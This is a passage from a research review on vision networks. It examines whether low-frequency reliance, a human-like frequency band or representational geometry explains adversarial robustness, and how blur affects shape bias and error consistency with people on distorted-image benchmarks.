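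To impose a preference for low frequencies directly, they put a fixed Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels in front of a ResNet-18. This network's robustness was comparable to that achieved by the more elaborate methods. In a second version, they limited the input of another ResNet-18 to the 512 strongest of the training images' 3,072 principal components, since the strongest components of photographs are mostly low-frequency.

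Blurring the input is an intervention, so it is better evidence of a cause than the correlations. It should help because it cuts a perturbation of 8 cycles per image to about 6% of its amplitude before the trainable layers receive it. An attacker then has to use lower frequencies, where photographs have most of their power and a small change matters less.

Accuracy on corrupted images was highest with moderate blur and fell with either more or less. On CIFAR-10, most of the other networks lay close to the blurred networks' curve of accuracy against frequency preference, so frequency preference predicted their accuracy on corrupted images fairly well. On ImageNet, they lay further from the curve. Two adversarially trained ImageNet networks relied more on low frequencies than the standard one but did worse on ImageNet-C, which Li and colleagues attribute to their low accuracy on clean images.

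### The band that people use

If robustness came from low frequencies, one might expect people to depend on them too. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found that people depend mainly on a narrow band in the middle of the spectrum instead. They used critical-band masking, a method that Harvey Fletcher developed for hearing and that vision scientists later applied to letters. It has four steps:

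1. Reduce a grey photograph to 20% of its contrast and add noise confined to a single octave. The seven octaves are centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image.
2. Ask a person or network to choose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle".
3. For each octave, find the strength of noise that lowers accuracy to 50%. If weak noise is enough, the observer depends heavily on that octave.
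4. Fit a bell curve to the sensitivities. Its width at half height, in octaves, is the bandwidth.

Noise disturbed fourteen people most at 28 to 56 cycles per image, a 1.00-octave band now known as the human channel. The researchers also tested 76 networks, whose bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The networks were therefore vulnerable to noise below and above the frequencies that disturb people.

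Networks with narrower bands tended to classify objects by shape rather than texture when the two conflicted. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation in this preference, and adding centre and peak sensitivity raised this to 51%. People, who have the narrowest band, chose the shape 99% of the time.

The results on adversarial robustness fit less well with the idea that a narrow band protects a network. Across all 76 networks, bandwidth had no significant relation to accuracy under attack. Among the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the same three properties explained 66% of the variation, but networks with wider bands were more robust. These networks differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, so the training must have widened the band. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing the band might improve robustness, but they leave open whether the relationship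 is causal.

### How wide is the human band?

The bandwidths depend on how they are defined. In the 2023 analysis, an octave's score rose by one point each time the noise needed to lower accuracy to 50% halved, and was zero if even the strongest noise didn't lower accuracy that far. Suppose a network scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 across the seven octaves. Its curve is four octaves wide at half height. A second network that tolerates twice as much noise in every octave scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and its curve is only three octaves wide. Some of the bandwidth gap between people and networks could therefore reflect people's greater tolerance of noise in general.

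*An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining bandwidth as the range of frequencies over which the critical noise power is no more than twice its minimum. This gives a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves for the same 14 people. The researchers also scanned the brains of ten people while they looked at noisy photographs, and tried to identify the object in each photograph from the brain activity. The noise that interfered most with this was centred near 19 cycles per image, close to the band that matters for people's answers. A 1.5-octave band around 19 runs from about 11 to 32 cycles, so it barely overlaps the original human channel.

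The scans covered the ventral stream, the series of areas from V1 to the ventral temporal cortex that supports object recognition. The frequency band that mattered for identifying the object stayed about two octaves wide along the stream, while tolerance of noise rose eightfold. The researchers conclude that V1 sets the band and later areas remove the noise. They suggest that the visual system gives up useful information at other frequencies to gain robustness, but the scans didn't test this.

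*Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) tested whether networks have wider bands because they use more of the information in an image. It compared 18 networks with ideal observers, which are calculations that make the best possible use of the available information. The ideal observers depended most on the lowest frequencies and progressively less on higher ones. The networks had a band about two octaves wide, so they were not using the whole informative range. Two octaves is also not far from the revised human figure, although this task had 1,000 categories instead of 16.

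### Guidance from successive visual areas

Networks trained to match areas beyond V1 make it possible to compare the low-frequency explanation with the human-channel one. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used scans of a person who had viewed thousands of photographs. For each of seven visual areas, a network first learned to predict the area's response to an image. A ResNet-18 then learned to classify 50 ImageNet categories while also matching these predicted responses, by minimising

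$$L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\|h(x)-g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the ResNet's attempt at the response to image $x$, $g(x)$ is the predicted response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the brain data.

Guidance from later areas generally made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. Guidance from random signals or from responses to the wrong images did not, so the benefit depended on information about the photographs. The ranking of the areas is less certain because the most useful one, the temporal-occipital area (TO), also had the cleanest scan data, which could explain part of its advantage.

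Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, measured which frequencies these networks relied on. They attacked each network, kept the perturbations that changed a correct answer, and calculated what share of the perturbations' power lay in each band. They then correlated the change in each share with the gain in robustness, both relative to a standard network:

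| Frequencies (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 0.98 | below 0.001 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 | 0.004 |

These correlations are very strong, and other attack methods gave similar frequency profiles. However, the correlations are based on only ten networks, and the one for 7–14 cycles would not be significant after correcting for testing six bands. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so a network that relies less on the highest octave must rely more on other frequencies. Taken at face value, the table supports both explanations.

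### Imposing the preferences by phase scrambling

To find out whether either preference causes robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to have it. They did this by scrambling phases in some of the training images. Scrambling destroys the structure that a frequency carries but leaves the amount of energy at that frequency unchanged. If $\phi$ is the original phase at some frequency and $\phi_r$ a random one, the new phase is

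$$\phi'=\angle\big(M e^{\mathrm{i}\phi}+(1-M)\,e^{\mathrm{i}\phi_r}\big),$$

where $\angle$ takes the angle of a complex number. The mask $M$ is 1 at frequencies to preserve and 0 at frequencies to scramble, with values in between for a gradual transition.

Ordinary filtering only removes the unwanted frequencies. Scrambling fills them with energy unrelated to the label, so a network that relies on them makes mistakes during training, which pushes it to stop using them.

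The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the same 50 categories from five random starting points for each condition. In most conditions, they altered 30% of the training images to create a weak bias and 50% to create a strong one. They tested the networks by applying multi-step attacks to unaltered photographs, with the maximum change to each pixel ranging from 1/255 to 7/255 of the brightness range.

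| Frequencies left intact in the altered images | Adversarial robustness compared with standard training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, especially with a strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Those passed by a Gaussian blur of 1.5 pixels | Similar or slightly higher |
| Those passed by a mixture of Gaussian blurs | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in half the altered images, below 3.5 cycles in the rest | Lower |
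| All except the human channel | Lower |
| All except those below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

The fixed blur came from Li's blur layer and the mixture from Jang and Tong's blur training. Shao and colleagues included both because earlier studies had not established which low frequencies matter most for robustness. Both masks also preserve part of the human channel, which might have produced the gains that those studies credited to low frequencies. If so, preserving only the human channel should have worked best, but it was the only one of the first four conditions that lowered robustness.

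A failed manipulation can't explain this, because the perturbations against the human-channel networks did shift towards 28–56 cycles. The correlation of 0.98 between reliance on a band and robustness was evidently of little use for predicting what would happen if a network was made to rely on that band.

### How much do low frequencies contribute?

The low-frequency networks gained some robustness, but the gain may not be large enough to explain the effect of brain guidance. For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues trained further low-frequency networks with the same recipe as the brain-guided ones, starting from pretrained weights. The network biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted its reliance towards low frequencies about twice as far as the guided networks had, but was no more robust than any of them. The network trained with mixed masks shifted up to four times as far,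 but only matched the robustness of the network guided by the lateral occipital area, whose reliance on low frequencies had barely changed.

This is good evidence that the shift towards low frequencies can't account for most of the benefit of brain guidance. The shift is still relevant, since matching a brain-guided network without any brain data is a real gain. This is also consistent with the modest protection against attacks that blur training had given.

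The researchers repeated the main experiment with ordinary filtering. None of the networks trained on filtered images became more robust than the standard one. However, filtering was a less precise way than scrambling to change which frequencies the networks relied on, so the scrambling results are the better test. For example, training on images filtered to preserve frequencies below 3.5 cycles increased reliance most in other octaves.

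The imposed preferences also did not make the networks much more like the brain. Shao and colleagues used representational similarity analysis on 1,000 photographs to compare the networks with V1, V4 (an intermediate area) and TO. Most of the biased networks matched the brain about as well as standard ones. Strong training with mixed masks slightly improved the match to V1 and V4, but the match remained far below that of the guided networks.

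The evidence against the human channel is weaker than it appears in the table. Preserving only that band means scrambling all the lower frequencies, and scrambling just those below 3.5 cycles was enough to lower robustness. The harm could therefore come from losing the low frequencies rather than from relying on the human channel. The combined condition has the same problem, since half of its altered images had scrambled low frequencies and none preserved both bands. A cleaner test would keep both bands intact in the same image and scramble the rest. If the 2026 estimate of the human band is right, the experiments also targeted a range about an octave too high.

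All of these robustness tests used adversarial perturbations, and the results could differ for noise, blur and fog. In the VOneNet, replacing high-frequency filters with low-frequency ones improved accuracy on noise and blur but lowered it in fog and under adversarial attack. That experiment changed individual filters, whereas phase scrambling biases the whole network through its training images. The later layers can make a network rely more on low frequencies by giving more weight to the low-frequency filters it already has, so the experiments by Shao and colleagues don't show how a different set of filters would affect robustness.

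Li's blur layer is closer to a change in the architecture, and it produced larger gains. Shao and colleagues object that such a layer also changes the gradients used in both training and the attack, so its benefit may not come from the frequency preference alone. They suggest constraining the preferred frequencies of individual units instead.

### Robustness from the arrangement of responses

Shao and colleagues themselves offer a geometric explanation. Each image produces a pattern of activity in a layer, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Images of cats form one cloud of points, called a manifold, and images of trucks form another. If the clouds are compact and a flat boundary separates them easily, a small change in an image is less likely to move its point across the boundary. Features that stay stable across different views of an object help to keep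 the clouds compact. A preference for certain frequencies could therefore be a by-product of this arrangement.

A simplified case makes the argument more precise. Suppose each cloud is a ball of radius $R$, the centres are a distance $D$ apart, and the boundary lies halfway between them. Suppose also that a change of size $\|\delta\|$ in the image moves its point by at most $\kappa\|\delta\|$. No perturbation can change the answer if

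$$\|\delta\|<\frac{D/2-R}{\kappa}.$$

With $D=10$, $R=4$ and $\kappa=2$, the network is safe against perturbations smaller than 0.5. Reducing the radius to 3 doubles this limit, and so does halving $\kappa$. A network with low gain at the frequencies an attacker uses has a smaller $\kappa$ for those perturbations, which raises the limit. Both explanations can therefore be partly right.

The best evidence that geometry affects robustness comes from *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*. Category manifolds become smaller and easier to separate from earlier to later areas of the human ventral stream. Neurally guided networks acquired these properties, which predicted how much robustness they gained. Training networks to match only the geometry of the brain's manifolds reproduced the pattern of greater robustness with guidance from later areas, though only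 qualitatively. This result is stronger evidence than the correlations because it comes from an intervention.

Greater smoothness doesn't fully explain the benefit of guidance. A network is smooth if small changes in the image change its output only a little. The same work compared guided networks with networks made equally smooth by a penalty on large weights, and the guided networks better resisted perturbations calculated on another network.

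A different geometric account concerns the images that a network assigns to a class, rather than its internal responses. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many dimensions these images span. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident in a chosen class, and repeated this many times. From the variances $\lambda_j$ along the principal components of the resulting images, they calculated the effective dimension

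$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

which is 1 if all the variation lies along one component and equals the number of components if it is spread evenly. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, each class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If a class fills nearly the whole space of images, every photograph lies close to images that the network would assign to that class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust.

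This correlation may partly follow from the method. A tiny change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples stay close to the random noise they started from, which varies in every direction. Making a robust network confident takes larger changes, which leave less of the noise. The dimension would then partly measure the same thing as robustness.

Geometric measures can also conflict with accuracy. In Kong's comparison of 40 networks, the decay of the eigenspectrum, which also describes how responses are arranged, predicted adversarial accuracy poorly. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 45 small fully connected networks on handwritten digits against three types of single-step attack. The type of training that appeared most effective against the attack it used also let perturbations move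 the responses furthest, relative to the typical distance between clean images.

Much of that disagreement comes from unequal attacks. At the same nominal strength, one attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23 points and another by less than 6, and the training method that looked best had been tested against the weaker attack. When the researchers used the stronger attack at its highest setting, networks trained with that method lost 72 points, while networks trained against the stronger attack lost 33. The responses of the networks that lost more accuracy also moved further, so accuracy and geometry then gave the same ranking.

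## Do newer models and people fail on the same distorted images?

On a standard set of distorted photographs, some large models are now more accurate than people who see each picture only briefly, but the models and people still get different pictures wrong. This difference could come from convolution, from the training images, or from how researchers compare networks with people. Most of the networks discussed so far can't be used to identify the cause, because they were fairly small and trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

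### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. An algorithm called neural style transfer makes them by repainting one photograph with the surface patterns of a second. If an observer picks the shape's category $N_s$ times and the texture's category $N_t$ times, the shape bias is

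$$\frac{N_s}{N_s+N_t}.$$

People score 0.96 on the usual set of 1,200 such images, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often choose the texture. The researchers proposed that these networks rely more on texture than on overall shape. They pointed out that a network restricted to small patches of an image still classifies ImageNet photographs well, even though it can't combine the parts of an object.

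The score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, so a network can have a high shape bias while recognising very little. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks classified images that showed only an object's outline and a conflicting texture. They chose the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, which gives a shape bias of about 0.56, but their answers matched neither in the other 38%. People who were told to go by shape were right 87% of the time.

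When the shape and texture in an image suggest different classes, convolutional networks trained with less drastic cropping and with added blur, noise and colour changes usually choose the shape, so a preference for texture is not built into convolution.

### Removing one cue at a time

A network that follows texture when texture and shape conflict may still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph. In 2025, Burgert and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture* by weakening one cue at a time and measuring accuracy. Weakening shape reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks more than weakening texture did, which suggested that they rely more on shape.

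*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two changes may not have been equally severe. A network can lose more accuracy either because it relies on the missing cue or because the change removed more of the information that distinguishes the categories.

Their remedy is a common scale for the damage. They describe each image by a fixed set of wavelet measurements, which don't come from any of the tested networks, and find the combinations of measurements that best separate 16 categories of clean photographs. Let $J$ be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a distortion is then

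$$1-\frac{J_{\text{distorted}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If $J$ falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion, which smoothly bends the image, to weaken shape. When the two distortions did equal damage to the images, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur, which supports the original claim about texture.

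But this doesn't show that the mismatch in severity explains the earlier result, because Jiang and colleagues changed the distortion as well as the scale. Burgert weakened shape by cutting the image into patches and shuffling them, and Jiang and colleagues replaced this method because it also creates false edges. With the new distortion, four of the five networks lost more accuracy under blur even at the example settings, before any matching of severity.

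The damage scale has a weakness too, because it fits up to 512 components to only 800 photographs. Some of the separation between clean categories may therefore be accidental, and any change to the images would then reduce it. Blur also removes shape information as well as texture. At the example setting, it lowered one of the two shape measures to 57% of its original value.

### Five convolutional networks and five transformers

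The same experiments compared the two architectures. The table shows how much of its clean accuracy each network kept at the example settings, in per cent:

| Network | Type | Blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| InceptionV3 | Convolutional | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | Convolutional | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 75.5 | 72.7 |
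| ViT, trained on ImageNet | Transformer | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 79.5 | 84.2 |
| ViT, trained as part of CLIP | Transformer | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| BEiTv2 | Transformer | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| DeiT3 | Transformer | 93.5 | 85.3 |

On average, the transformers kept 84% of their accuracy under blur and the convolutional networks kept 68%. Under grid distortion, the transformers again kept 84% and the convolutional networks kept 72%. The transformers' advantage under blur fits the earlier finding that adversarial perturbations against them have lower frequencies.

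However, the networks also differ in how they were trained, which could explain much of the gap. DeiT3's training recipe includes blurred and grey copies of the images, so its 93.5% under blur is partly due to having trained on blurred images. The plain ViT trained on ImageNet did slightly worse under blur than EfficientNet. To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers would have to train both types on the same images with the same alterations.

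Jiang and colleagues also tested how well each network's features predicted brain activity. They fitted the predictions on brain scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. Then they gave the networks distorted copies of other photographs and tried to predict the people's responses to the originals. The predictions got worse for both types of network, but less so for transformers. This shows that the transformers' features are more stable, but not that transformers respond to a distorted image as people do, because the people never saw the distorted copies.

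### Counting shared errors

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on completely different images. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide, beyond what chance would produce. It is a statistic known as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. The second formula gives the agreement to expect if their errors were independent.

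Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. Then $p_{\text{exp}}=0.64+0.04=0.68$, and $\kappa$ depends on how many of their 20 errors they share:

| Shared errors | Both right | Both wrong | $p_{\text{obs}}$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

The measure records only whether each answer is right, so if a person calls a blurred cat a dog and the network calls it a bottle, they count as agreeing.

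The standard test is the model-vs-human benchmark, which has 17 sets of images. Twelve use distortions of adjustable strength, such as noise, and the other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and pictures in altered styles. People took the test much as in the 2018 comparison by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, seeing each image for only 200 milliseconds. A network's score is its average $\kappa$ with the individual people. The average $\kappa$ between two people is 0.43, so people share only some of their errors with each other.

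### Blurring the test images

Until recently, the model with the most human-like errors was Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. Researchers can use it as a classifier by checking which category label best helps it reconstruct an image from a noisy copy. Its error consistency with people was 0.31. One explanation was that learning to generate images makes a model process images more as people do.

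Wolff and colleagues proposed a simpler cause. Imagen shrinks its input to 64×64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They tested this explanation on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large transformer that learned to match images with captions but doesn't generate pictures. Without retraining it, they either blurred the test images or shrank them to 64×64 pixels and enlarged them again.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
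|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion weights | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images ($\sigma=2.5$ pixels) | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's, and blurring them raised it from 0.28 to 0.37, halfway between Imagen's score and the human one. A model therefore doesn't need to generate images to make errors this human-like. It is less certain that resizing accounts for all of Imagen's lead, because Wolff and colleagues didn't test Imagen on larger images.

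Accuracy fell by six percentage points with blur and three with shrinking. This drop might explain some of the gain, since two observers can agree completely only if they are equally accurate. With accuracies of 0.78 and 0.72, the highest possible $\kappa$ is 0.84. But matching people's average accuracy isn't enough. Imagen's accuracy is 0.71, almost the same as people's, but its error consistency is well below that of OpenCLIP with blurred images.

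The last row of the table comes from a filter that the researchers optimised for error consistency. The filter could pass any mixture of frequencies, but it too kept mainly low ones. The researchers optimised it on the same images they used to test it, so 0.38 is probably too high, but the filter's shape is evidence that blur is close to the best choice. High-pass filtering sharply reduced accuracy and left little error consistency.

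Blur helped almost every model that Wolff and colleagues tried, including a ResNet-101 and other convolutional networks. It helped OpenCLIP transformers most, so the difference in errors that blur removes is not unique to convolutional networks. Among these transformers, the gains were larger for those with 14-pixel patches than for those with 32-pixel ones. The researchers suggest that small patches make a transformer rely more on fine texture.

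Error consistency peaked at a moderate blur and then fell as blur increased, while shape bias kept rising. A blur of 3 pixels raised a standard ResNet-101's shape bias to 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 that other researchers got by retraining a ResNet-50 on noisy images. A high shape bias is therefore a poor sign that a model makes human-like errors. Imagen, with a shape bias of 0.99, is another example.

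### What people see in 200 milliseconds

Wolff and colleagues argue that blur makes a model's errors more human by giving the model roughly the image that reaches a person's visual cortex. Their evidence is the contrast sensitivity function, which is the inverse of the faintest contrast at which a person can detect a grating at each spatial frequency. With unlimited viewing time, people are most sensitive to middle frequencies, but with short exposures peak sensitivity moves towards low ones.

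The researchers calculated this function for a 200-millisecond exposure and for images 3 degrees wide, as in the benchmark. The Gaussian blur that fitted it best had a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, as did the blur that gave the highest error consistency. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they weighted each frequency by its typical power in photographs when judging the fit. About two thirds of the weight therefore fell below 3 cycles per image, where a blur of this size changes almost nothing.

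A second test, which doesn't depend on that weighting, used the human sensitivity function itself as the filter. Error consistency was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best blur. Some of the disagreement between models and people therefore arises because the comparison gives the model a sharper image than the person receives.

The best blur doesn't fit the original estimate of the human channel very well, because it removes most of the amplitude even at the channel's lower edge. It keeps about 41% of the amplitude at 19 cycles per image, the centre of the band found in the later brain scans.

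Blurring the test images also seems to bring a network's errors closer to people's than training on blurred images does. The blur-trained networks of Jang and Tong had error consistencies well below 0.2, but they were smaller networks trained on ImageNet, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for a difference is that a network trained on blurred images stops making the mistakes that blur causes in people.

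All these results apply to images that people see only briefly. With more time, people move their eyes and make few mistakes on these images, and lapses of attention cause a larger share of those mistakes. Error consistency would then be too noisy to compare models.

### Silhouettes and repeated objects

Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes a study, published in *iScience* in September 2026, that tested people and more than 200 networks on images that separate overall shape from local detail. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which kept the object's internal details but destroyed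 the large outline.

None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. When only the silhouette was left, the networks were consistently less accurate than people. The sample included many architectures and training methods, so convolution alone can't be the cause of the gap. Some of the networks' wrong answers were also nothing like what a person would say. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* reports that AI sometimes mistakes manipulated images for crossword puzzles.

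These results are consistent with the largest models' high average accuracy on model-vs-human, where silhouettes are only one of 17 sets of images. Silhouettes also pose a different problem from noise or blur, because they keep the object's outline clear but remove everything inside it. The outline's sharp edge contains high frequencies as well as low ones. A network that relies more on low frequencies won't necessarily recognise a silhouette, since it still has to identify the object from the arrangement of its parts.

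### More accurate than people, and less like them

Both ViT-22B and the unblurred OpenCLIP model are more accurate than people on average across the 17 sets. Wolff and colleagues also cite LAION-C, a 2025 benchmark built for models trained on images from the web, as evidence that models now outperform people on some distortions. The three large models in their table date from 2022 and 2023, so the best systems of late 2026 may well do better. People scored 0.72 after seeing each image for a fifth of a second, and they would score higher if they could look for longer.

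More training data and larger models have evidently improved accuracy much more than agreement with people. ViT-22B is the most accurate model in the table and has the lowest error consistency. This is partly because $\kappa$ can't be high when a model is much more accurate than the person it is compared with. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 images right and the person from the earlier example gets 80. Even if the person also fails on both of the model's errors, $\kappa$ is only 0.15, and it would be zero for a perfect model.

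Wolff and colleagues calculated the best possible trade-off between accuracy and error consistency with people on the benchmark. For a given number of correct answers, a model agrees most with people if it gets right the images that most of them got right. Across all possible numbers of correct answers, the maximum error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. This exceeds the 0.43 between people because a model can match the majority, while each person also makes mistakes that the others don't. The best model so far is well below that maximum, so models could become both more accurate and more human-like. Above roughly human accuracy, though, further gains in accuracy lower the highest error consistency a model can reach.

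Wolff and colleagues think the formula is not the only cause of the conflict, because a model that outperforms people must be using features that people don't. If so, whether to remove fine detail depends on the purpose. A car that has to recognise a pedestrian in bad light needs the extra accuracy, even if it comes from features people don't use. Someone predicting which road signs drivers will misread at a glance would do better with the blurred model, although it makes more mistakes.
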